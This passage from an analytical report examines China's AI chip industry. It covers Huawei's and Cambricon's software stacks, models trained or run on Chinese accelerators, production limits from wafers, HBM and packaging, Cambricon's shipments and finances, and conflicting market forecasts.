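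Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, first released in 2018. Like CUDA, it consists of a driver, a runtime that manages programs on the chip, and libraries of operators. An adapter lets PyTorch models run on Ascend, and developers can write missing operators in a language called Ascend C. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but thinks it could improve quickly as more Chinese AI companies use it and report problems to Huawei.

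Cambricon has taken a similar route with fewer resources. It designed its own instruction set (the basic commands a chip can carry out) and a software platform called NeuWare. A customer moving from Nvidia has to adapt its operators to NeuWare and then test and tune its models again. Cambricon had 887 research and development employees for both chips and software in 2025, according to Liao.

Other companies try to make switching from Nvidia easier by building chips that work in a similar way. Hygon's accelerators resemble AMD's, so customers can use tools based on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and change less of their code. Moore Threads and MetaX also build general-purpose GPUs. These designs adapt more easily to new kinds of models, but they devote less of the chip to AI arithmetic than Cambricon's chips do. Code written for CUDA may also run slowly on them until engineers tune it.

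Chipmakers often advertise "Day 0" support, meaning that a new model runs on their chips the day it is released. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Cambricon supported both versions and published its code, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads also had support ready, while MetaX, Kunlunxin and T-Head supported only the smaller version, V4-Flash. By November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new SenseTime model at launch, according to Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

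Day 0 support is now too common to distinguish Cambricon from its rivals, and it is weak evidence of speed or reliability. Liao notes that long-term use depends on how many operators the software covers, how stable it is and how much engineering help customers get.

### Inference in practice

The table lists the main public cases of models trained or run on Chinese chips, and who reported each result.

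| Model | Chips | Stage | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16 Ascend 910 | Inference | Worked after 12 software patches | Independent user |
| MiniMax M4 | Ascend 950DT | Inference | 1,589 tokens per second per chip | Developer working with Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Cambricon, chip not specified | Inference | Ran at launch | Chipmaker |
| DeepSeek-R2 | Ascend, chip not specified | Training | Not completed | Analysts and press |
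| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ascend 910C | Post-training | Completed | Research institute |
| LongCat-2.0 | More than 50,000 unnamed Chinese chips | All stages | Completed | Developer |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training | Completed | Developer, through the press |

DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in inference. The figure comes from press reports in early 2025, so the model tested and the settings used are unclear. On paper, the 910C has 81% of the H100's peak rate and 96% of its memory bandwidth. If the 60% is right, some of the chip's capacity went unused, and immature software is a likely reason.

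*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the software's problems in more detail, from a user's perspective. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The models did not work until Yu made twelve changes to Huawei's inference software. One error silently corrupted the output when the model was split between two groups of chips. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to increase speed, and the chips sometimes crashed the program under heavy use.

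After these changes, one of the models matched or exceeded its reference scores on two tests of answering questions about images. Yu tested only one server and did not compare its speed with Nvidia's, but the study shows how much work a capable user may face after buying the chips.

More recent reports are more favorable to Huawei. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300, according to *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026). But this compares different models as well as different chips, and much of the result may come from M4's design. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that M4 uses only about 0.2% of the available data in its attention calculations, and that MiniMax's founder says its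 efficiency rose 55-fold in two months.

DeepSeek has provided evidence that others can check. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. Smaller chipmakers mostly offer their own benchmarks. Iluvatar CoreX, for instance, says its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 in selected inference tests.

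### Training on Chinese chips

Training has been harder than inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. It then went back to Nvidia chips. It also trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, although Ascend chips can run the finished model.

The Shenzhen institute showed that a model of this size could be post-trained on Ascend. With publicly available software settings, its 910C chips used only 11.67% of their peak capacity for the model's arithmetic. The institute raised this to 34.22% by dividing the work differently, rewriting slow operators, and reducing the time the chips spent waiting for data.

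*SLAI T-Rex* is more useful than an announcement because it documents where the time went, but it may not be fully independent of Huawei. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a similar project, possibly the same one, on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in Shenzhen.

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in mid-June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. The food-delivery company Meituan then released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, states that the company did all the training on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of AI-only chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

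Meituan has not named the chip. According to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* by xyzlabs, observers think it was the Ascend 910C, partly because each die had 64 GB of memory. That matches the 910C but not the Siyuan 590, which has 80 GB, or the 690, which would have about 98 GB per die.

If the chips were 910Cs, a rough calculation suggests that Meituan used them inefficiently. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. LongCat-2.0 uses 48 billion parameters per token and trained on 35 trillion tokens:

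- Operations needed: 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 10²⁵
- Time for one 910C at its peak rate: about 146,000 days

Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which would mean the chips averaged less than a tenth of their peak rate. Their actual rate could be higher if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator or included testing time. Even so, Meituan says the run had no irrecoverable failures, and in the company's own tests the model performs close to leading Western models of early 2026.

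China Telecom pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). The researchers redesigned the model to suit the chip, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek may try training on Ascend chips again. It plans to use them for V5, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

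### Evidence for Cambricon's chips

The table lists no training run on a Cambricon chip. Cambricon says it has improved its training software and expanded the range of models it supports, but no named large model backs this claim. Liao considers the Siyuan 590 good enough for inference and some training.

Cambricon's growing sales to internet companies are stronger evidence that its chips are useful, because these companies test chips before placing large orders. They most likely use the chips for inference. But orders do not show how fast the chips run or how much engineering work they need, and export controls left buyers with few alternatives.

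Liao cites public reports that a China Mobile computing centre in Harbin, opened in August 2024 with more than 18,000 accelerators, used a meaningful number of Siyuan 590s. But if ByteDance's reported purchases are accurate, they left only about 5,000 of that year's output for all other customers, so 590s can have made up only a minority of the centre's chips.

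## Production limits and analysts' forecasts

Cambricon is on course to ship roughly 200,000 chips in 2026, short of its reported target of 500,000. It competes with Huawei for scarce wafers and memory. Most forecasters still expect the two to gain the most from Nvidia's decline in China, but Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

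### The scarcest input

A finished accelerator needs working dies, memory and packaging. A company's output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

- Chips it has dies for: wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip
- Chips it has memory for: HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- Chips its packaging firms can assemble

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the rest.

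Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects occur at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these dies work, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same formula, about 18% of the Ascend 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the Ascend 950's smaller dies.

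### Wafers

*China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, estimates die sizes and yields for many Chinese chips. The last column of the table is calculated from these estimates and does not account for any packaging losses.

| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Dies per chip | Yield | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 580 | 650 | 1 | 45% | 37 |
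| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 750 | 1 | 70% | 48 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 690 | 650 | 2 | 25% | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 666 | 2 | 70% | 28 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 480 | 2 | 30% | 17 |
| T-Head PPU | 750 | 1 | 45% | 31 |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 750 | 1 | 55% | 38 |
| MetaX C600 | 700 | 2 | 45% | 17 |

The Siyuan 580 is a slightly slower relative of the 590. A wafer yields more than three times as many 580s as 690s. By Morgan Stanley's figures, each 690 is two and a half times as fast as a 580, but the 580s from one wafer have about 44% more combined peak speed. However, the 690 needs about 40% less HBM for the same speed, so Cambricon is better off making the 690 if HBM is scarcer than wafers, and the 580 if wafers are scarcer.

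These yields are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* gives a reported yield of 20% for both the 590 and the 690, which would reduce the number of 590s per wafer from 48 to 14.

Analysts also disagree about who makes the 590. Chan and colleagues add a 20% import markup to its price, as they do for the Ascend 910C, but none to the 580 or 690, so they seem to treat the 590 as a chip with foreign-made dies. TrendForce thinks SMIC makes it. JP Morgan estimated in 2025 that Cambricon would get only 25,000–30,000 large dies from SMIC that year, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That is about a quarter of the 590s Cambricon sold, so either the estimate was too low or most of the dies came from elsewhere.

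JP Morgan expected Chinese foundries to supply Huawei with the equivalent of 800,000–850,000 dies of 700 square millimetres in 2026, and Cambricon with 300,000–350,000. It expected Cambricon's supply to rise to 450,000–480,000 in 2027. Huawei's 2026 supply is enough silicon for about 700,000–745,000 Ascend 950s. Cambricon's is enough for about 300,000 Siyuan 590s or about 175,000 of the larger 690s.

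Wafers may not be the main limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre and better lines by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts the current output of all Chinese foundries on such lines at under 20,000 a month. At Morgan Stanley's yields, 500,000 Siyuan 690s would take about 4,100 wafers a month, which is less than a tenth of either SMIC estimate but more than a fifth of the TrendForce figure. Huawei also needs wafers for phone processors.

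SMIC has little spare capacity. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that SMIC had record quarterly revenue of US$3.0 billion and that its production lines were heavily used. TrendForce notes that restrictions on imported equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand, and that its switch to Chinese tools is making production less stable. SMIC has also faced pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs, according to American Affairs, while other firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance.

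Huawei's expansion could eventually help Cambricon. Patel and colleagues think Huawei is building its own foundries, which would free up capacity at SMIC. Huawei denies that it plans to build foundries, according to TrendForce.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that yields on SMIC's newer N+3 process would be too low for data-centre chips. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered smaller dies with advanced packaging as a solution. Huawei has taken this approach with the Ascend 950.

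### Memory and packaging

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. It estimates that these supplies are enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each.

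On those assumptions, the remaining quarter of CXMT's output would be enough for only about 85,000 chips with 80 GB each, the amount in a Siyuan 590. Cambricon would have to share that supply with T-Head, Kunlunxin, Biren and others. Yet Cambricon alone shipped more chips than that in the first half of 2026, so it probably gets most of its HBM elsewhere.

One likely source of HBM is stock bought before US restrictions took effect. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by then, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. The other 2.6 million stacks would be enough for about 520,000 chips with 80 GB each. T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin together shipped almost that many cards in 2025, so they may have little of this stock left.

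No Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM in 2026 is probably too high. *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. CXMT sent samples to T-Head and Cambricon in October, with yields of 20–30% compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026). Mass production could start in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware).

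Huawei has partly avoided the shortage. Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and that Huawei would make fewer chips than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. But Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in the first half of that year. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is still using stockpiled HBM for the 910C, and other memory for the 950PR.

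Packaging could become a tighter limit as chips grow. TrendForce reports that access to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, is severely constrained. Chan and colleagues estimate that one packaging wafer holds 30 single-die chips or 15 dual-die ones, so each dual-die Siyuan 690 uses twice the packaging capacity of a single-die 590. A failed package also wastes the good dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI, however, considers packaging one of China's strengths, because firms such as JCET have decades of experience.

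### Cambricon's plans and results

Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. Goldman Sachs expected the company to make 142,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Cambricon shipped 90,000–100,000 cards in the first half of 2026. At the same average price, its third-quarter revenue of 3.5 billion yuan corresponds to another 53,000–59,000 cards. If the fourth quarter is similar, it will ship about 200,000–220,000 for the year. A late surge in shipments is unlikely to close the gap. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes six months to process a wafer and that packaging and assembly take two more, so chips that ship in December have to enter production in about April.

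Cambricon also reportedly aims for 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026–2028. In April, Chan and colleagues forecast almost as much, with 20.9 billion yuan in 2026, 33.2 billion in 2027 and 44.3 billion in 2028. But Cambricon's revenue was only 9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for the year will be about 13 billion, and it will need to average more than 43 billion in each of the next two years to reach the goal.

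At the end of September, Cambricon held inventory worth 11.67 billion yuan. Its gross margin was about 55% in the first half, according to *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026). At that margin, selling the inventory would bring in about 26 billion yuan, or about two years of sales at the current pace.

Cambricon may be preparing for growth. It has good reason to buy early because its production cycle takes eight months and US sanctions could cut off its suppliers. Its inventory probably includes many unfinished chips and parts for the Siyuan 690, which Chan and colleagues expected to launch in the fourth quarter. Its steady margin also suggests that it has not had to cut prices to sell its chips.

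But the inventory could lose value. Buyers may want fewer 590s once the 690 is available, and Chan and colleagues report that some Chinese vendors have started cutting prices. ByteDance could shift its orders to another supplier. Some of the inventory may also be dies that Cambricon cannot finish because it lacks memory or packaging. The third-quarter total does not show how much of it is raw materials, unfinished chips or finished goods.

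### Forecasts

Forecasts of China's AI chip market differ partly because they count different things. Bernstein's market-share forecasts for 2026 come from TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI-Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Zuhair, in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, reports Bernstein's forecast that supply will exceed demand by 2028, and Aigazine gives the dollar figures. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) counts units. TrendForce has published one forecast for AI servers, which Deng reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026), and another for high-end chips, in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

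| Forecaster and date | Measure | Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, December 2025 | Market share, probably by value | 2026: Huawei about 50%, AMD 12%, Nvidia 8% | US controls hold Nvidia back while Chinese rivals grow |
| Bernstein, 2025 | US dollars | 2028: domestic supply of $91 billion, demand of $88 billion | Chinese firms overcome foundry and HBM limits |
| Morgan Stanley, April 2026 | Market value and domestic share | 2030: $67 billion, 86% domestic | Inference demand grows and US controls last |
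| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | High-end cloud accelerators | 2026: 2.12 million Chinese chips, over half from Huawei | Low yields and unstable HBM supply limit output |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | Share of AI server market | 2026: Chinese chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own chips 23%, foreign firms 21% | Beijing promotes domestic chips |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Share of high-end AI chip market | 2026: Chinese chips nearly 90% | Nvidia H200 imports remain uncertain |
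| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips and H100-equivalents | 2026: 1.5 million Huawei chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Huawei adds stockpiled, smuggled and non-HBM memory to domestic HBM |

TrendForce's June forecast and the August Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* both name Huawei and Cambricon as the main winners.

Bernstein's figure of 8% for Nvidia's 2026 share looks far too low against IDC's count for the first half of the year, which gave Nvidia 34% of shipments, or 678,000 of about 2 million cards. Even if Nvidia sold nothing in the second half, suppliers would have to ship about 8.5 million cards over the full year for its share to fall to 8%.

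However, the two figures may cover different products. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's share in China at zero and that no H200s had reached Chinese customers. IDC's count may therefore include older stock, unofficial imports or less powerful cards. Bernstein could still be roughly right about official sales of high-end chips.

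Huawei's results fit DIGITIMES's forecast better than Epoch AI's. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million cards in 2026, just over half of DIGITIMES's total. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. However, Epoch AI estimates production rather than shipments, and some chips made in late 2026 will ship in 2027.

### Self-sufficient in revenue, short of computing power

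Market shares count what companies sold and leave out what customers could not get, so a country can buy nearly all its chips from domestic suppliers and still have too few. In Bernstein's forecasts for 2026, for example, Nvidia and AMD together have 20% of the market, which leaves 80% for Chinese firms. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum post by gotodistance that reproduces Bernstein's figures, puts Chinese supply at $19 billion that year, which implies a total market of about $24 billion. Huawei's own revenue forecast of $12 billion is half of that total, in line with its forecast share.

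But Bernstein put demand at $37 billion in 2025 and expected it to keep growing. By these estimates, Chinese firms gain share in 2026 mainly because foreign supply disappears, and customers can't buy as many chips as they want. Bernstein expected the shortage to last through 2027.

Even if domestic supply matches demand in dollars in 2028, as Bernstein expects, it could provide much less computing power than the same money would buy abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, assuming that the 950DT costs $20,000. For inference that depends on memory bandwidth, however, Epoch AI finds the two chips about equal per dollar.

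Epoch AI estimates that the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will make in 2026 will have the computing power of 23 million H100s, about 26 times that of Huawei's output. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year. The Council on Foreign Relations also puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. It calculates that importing 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a single year until at least 2028.

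Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a limit. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will account for more of the gap with Nvidia. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

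### Suppliers for frontier AI

Huawei seems best placed to supply chips for China's most advanced AI models. It makes the most chips, sells them in large clusters, and has customers who have already trained large models on them. Its $12 billion forecast is based on orders for Ascend chips from companies including Alibaba (which owns T-Head), ByteDance (Cambricon's best-known customer) and Tencent.

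In the version of Huawei's roadmap that Epoch AI analysed, the Ascend 960 arrives in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each with twice the performance of the one before. Epoch AI expects the 970 to nearly match Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. SMIC's process will improve only slightly in that time, so Huawei must get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry in Ascend chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding.

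Huawei accelerated its roadmap in September 2026. Earlier launches could reduce its lag behind Nvidia, but they would not increase its supply of wafers or memory, and larger packages would use more of both per chip.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese developers can train large models with much less computing capacity than Colossus 2 has, but this leaves them less capacity to run experiments and serve users at the same time.

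Cambricon is the largest supplier outside Huawei and the internet groups, and the case for it rests mainly on inference. Chan and colleagues rank it second only to Huawei in cloud inference and report that large internet companies use the Siyuan 590 widely for search, advertising and recommendations. They also cite its years of joint work with ByteDance on hardware and software as a strength. They predict that the Siyuan 690 will run DeepSeek-R1 about 40% faster than the Ascend 950PR, but their model uses specifications rather than test results. Morgan Stanley also warns that it seeks business from companies its analysts cover.

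T-Head and Kunlunxin could become important by supplying their owners, even if they sell few chips to others. TrendForce expects chips designed by internet companies to take 23% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 20% in 2025. T-Head's owner, Alibaba, develops the leading Qwen models, so T-Head has a frontier developer within its own group. CXMT has given T-Head early HBM3E samples, which suggests that it sees T-Head as an important customer. But T-Head and Kunlunxin still need scarce wafers, and their owners continue to buy other companies' chips.

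The smaller firms are more likely to add capacity for inference than to supply the largest training clusters. MetaX uses older processes for some of its chips, which Chan and colleagues expect to give it steadier yields and supply but lower peak performance. Iluvatar CoreX has export-compliant chips made at TSMC, so it depends less on SMIC, though tighter US rules could end that arrangement. Hygon may gain as companies replace foreign hardware more generally. In a Bloomberg survey cited by TrendForce, executives expected to raise domestic chips' share of their accelerator budgets from 30% to 46% within a year, a shift that should favour Huawei and Hygon, according to the report.
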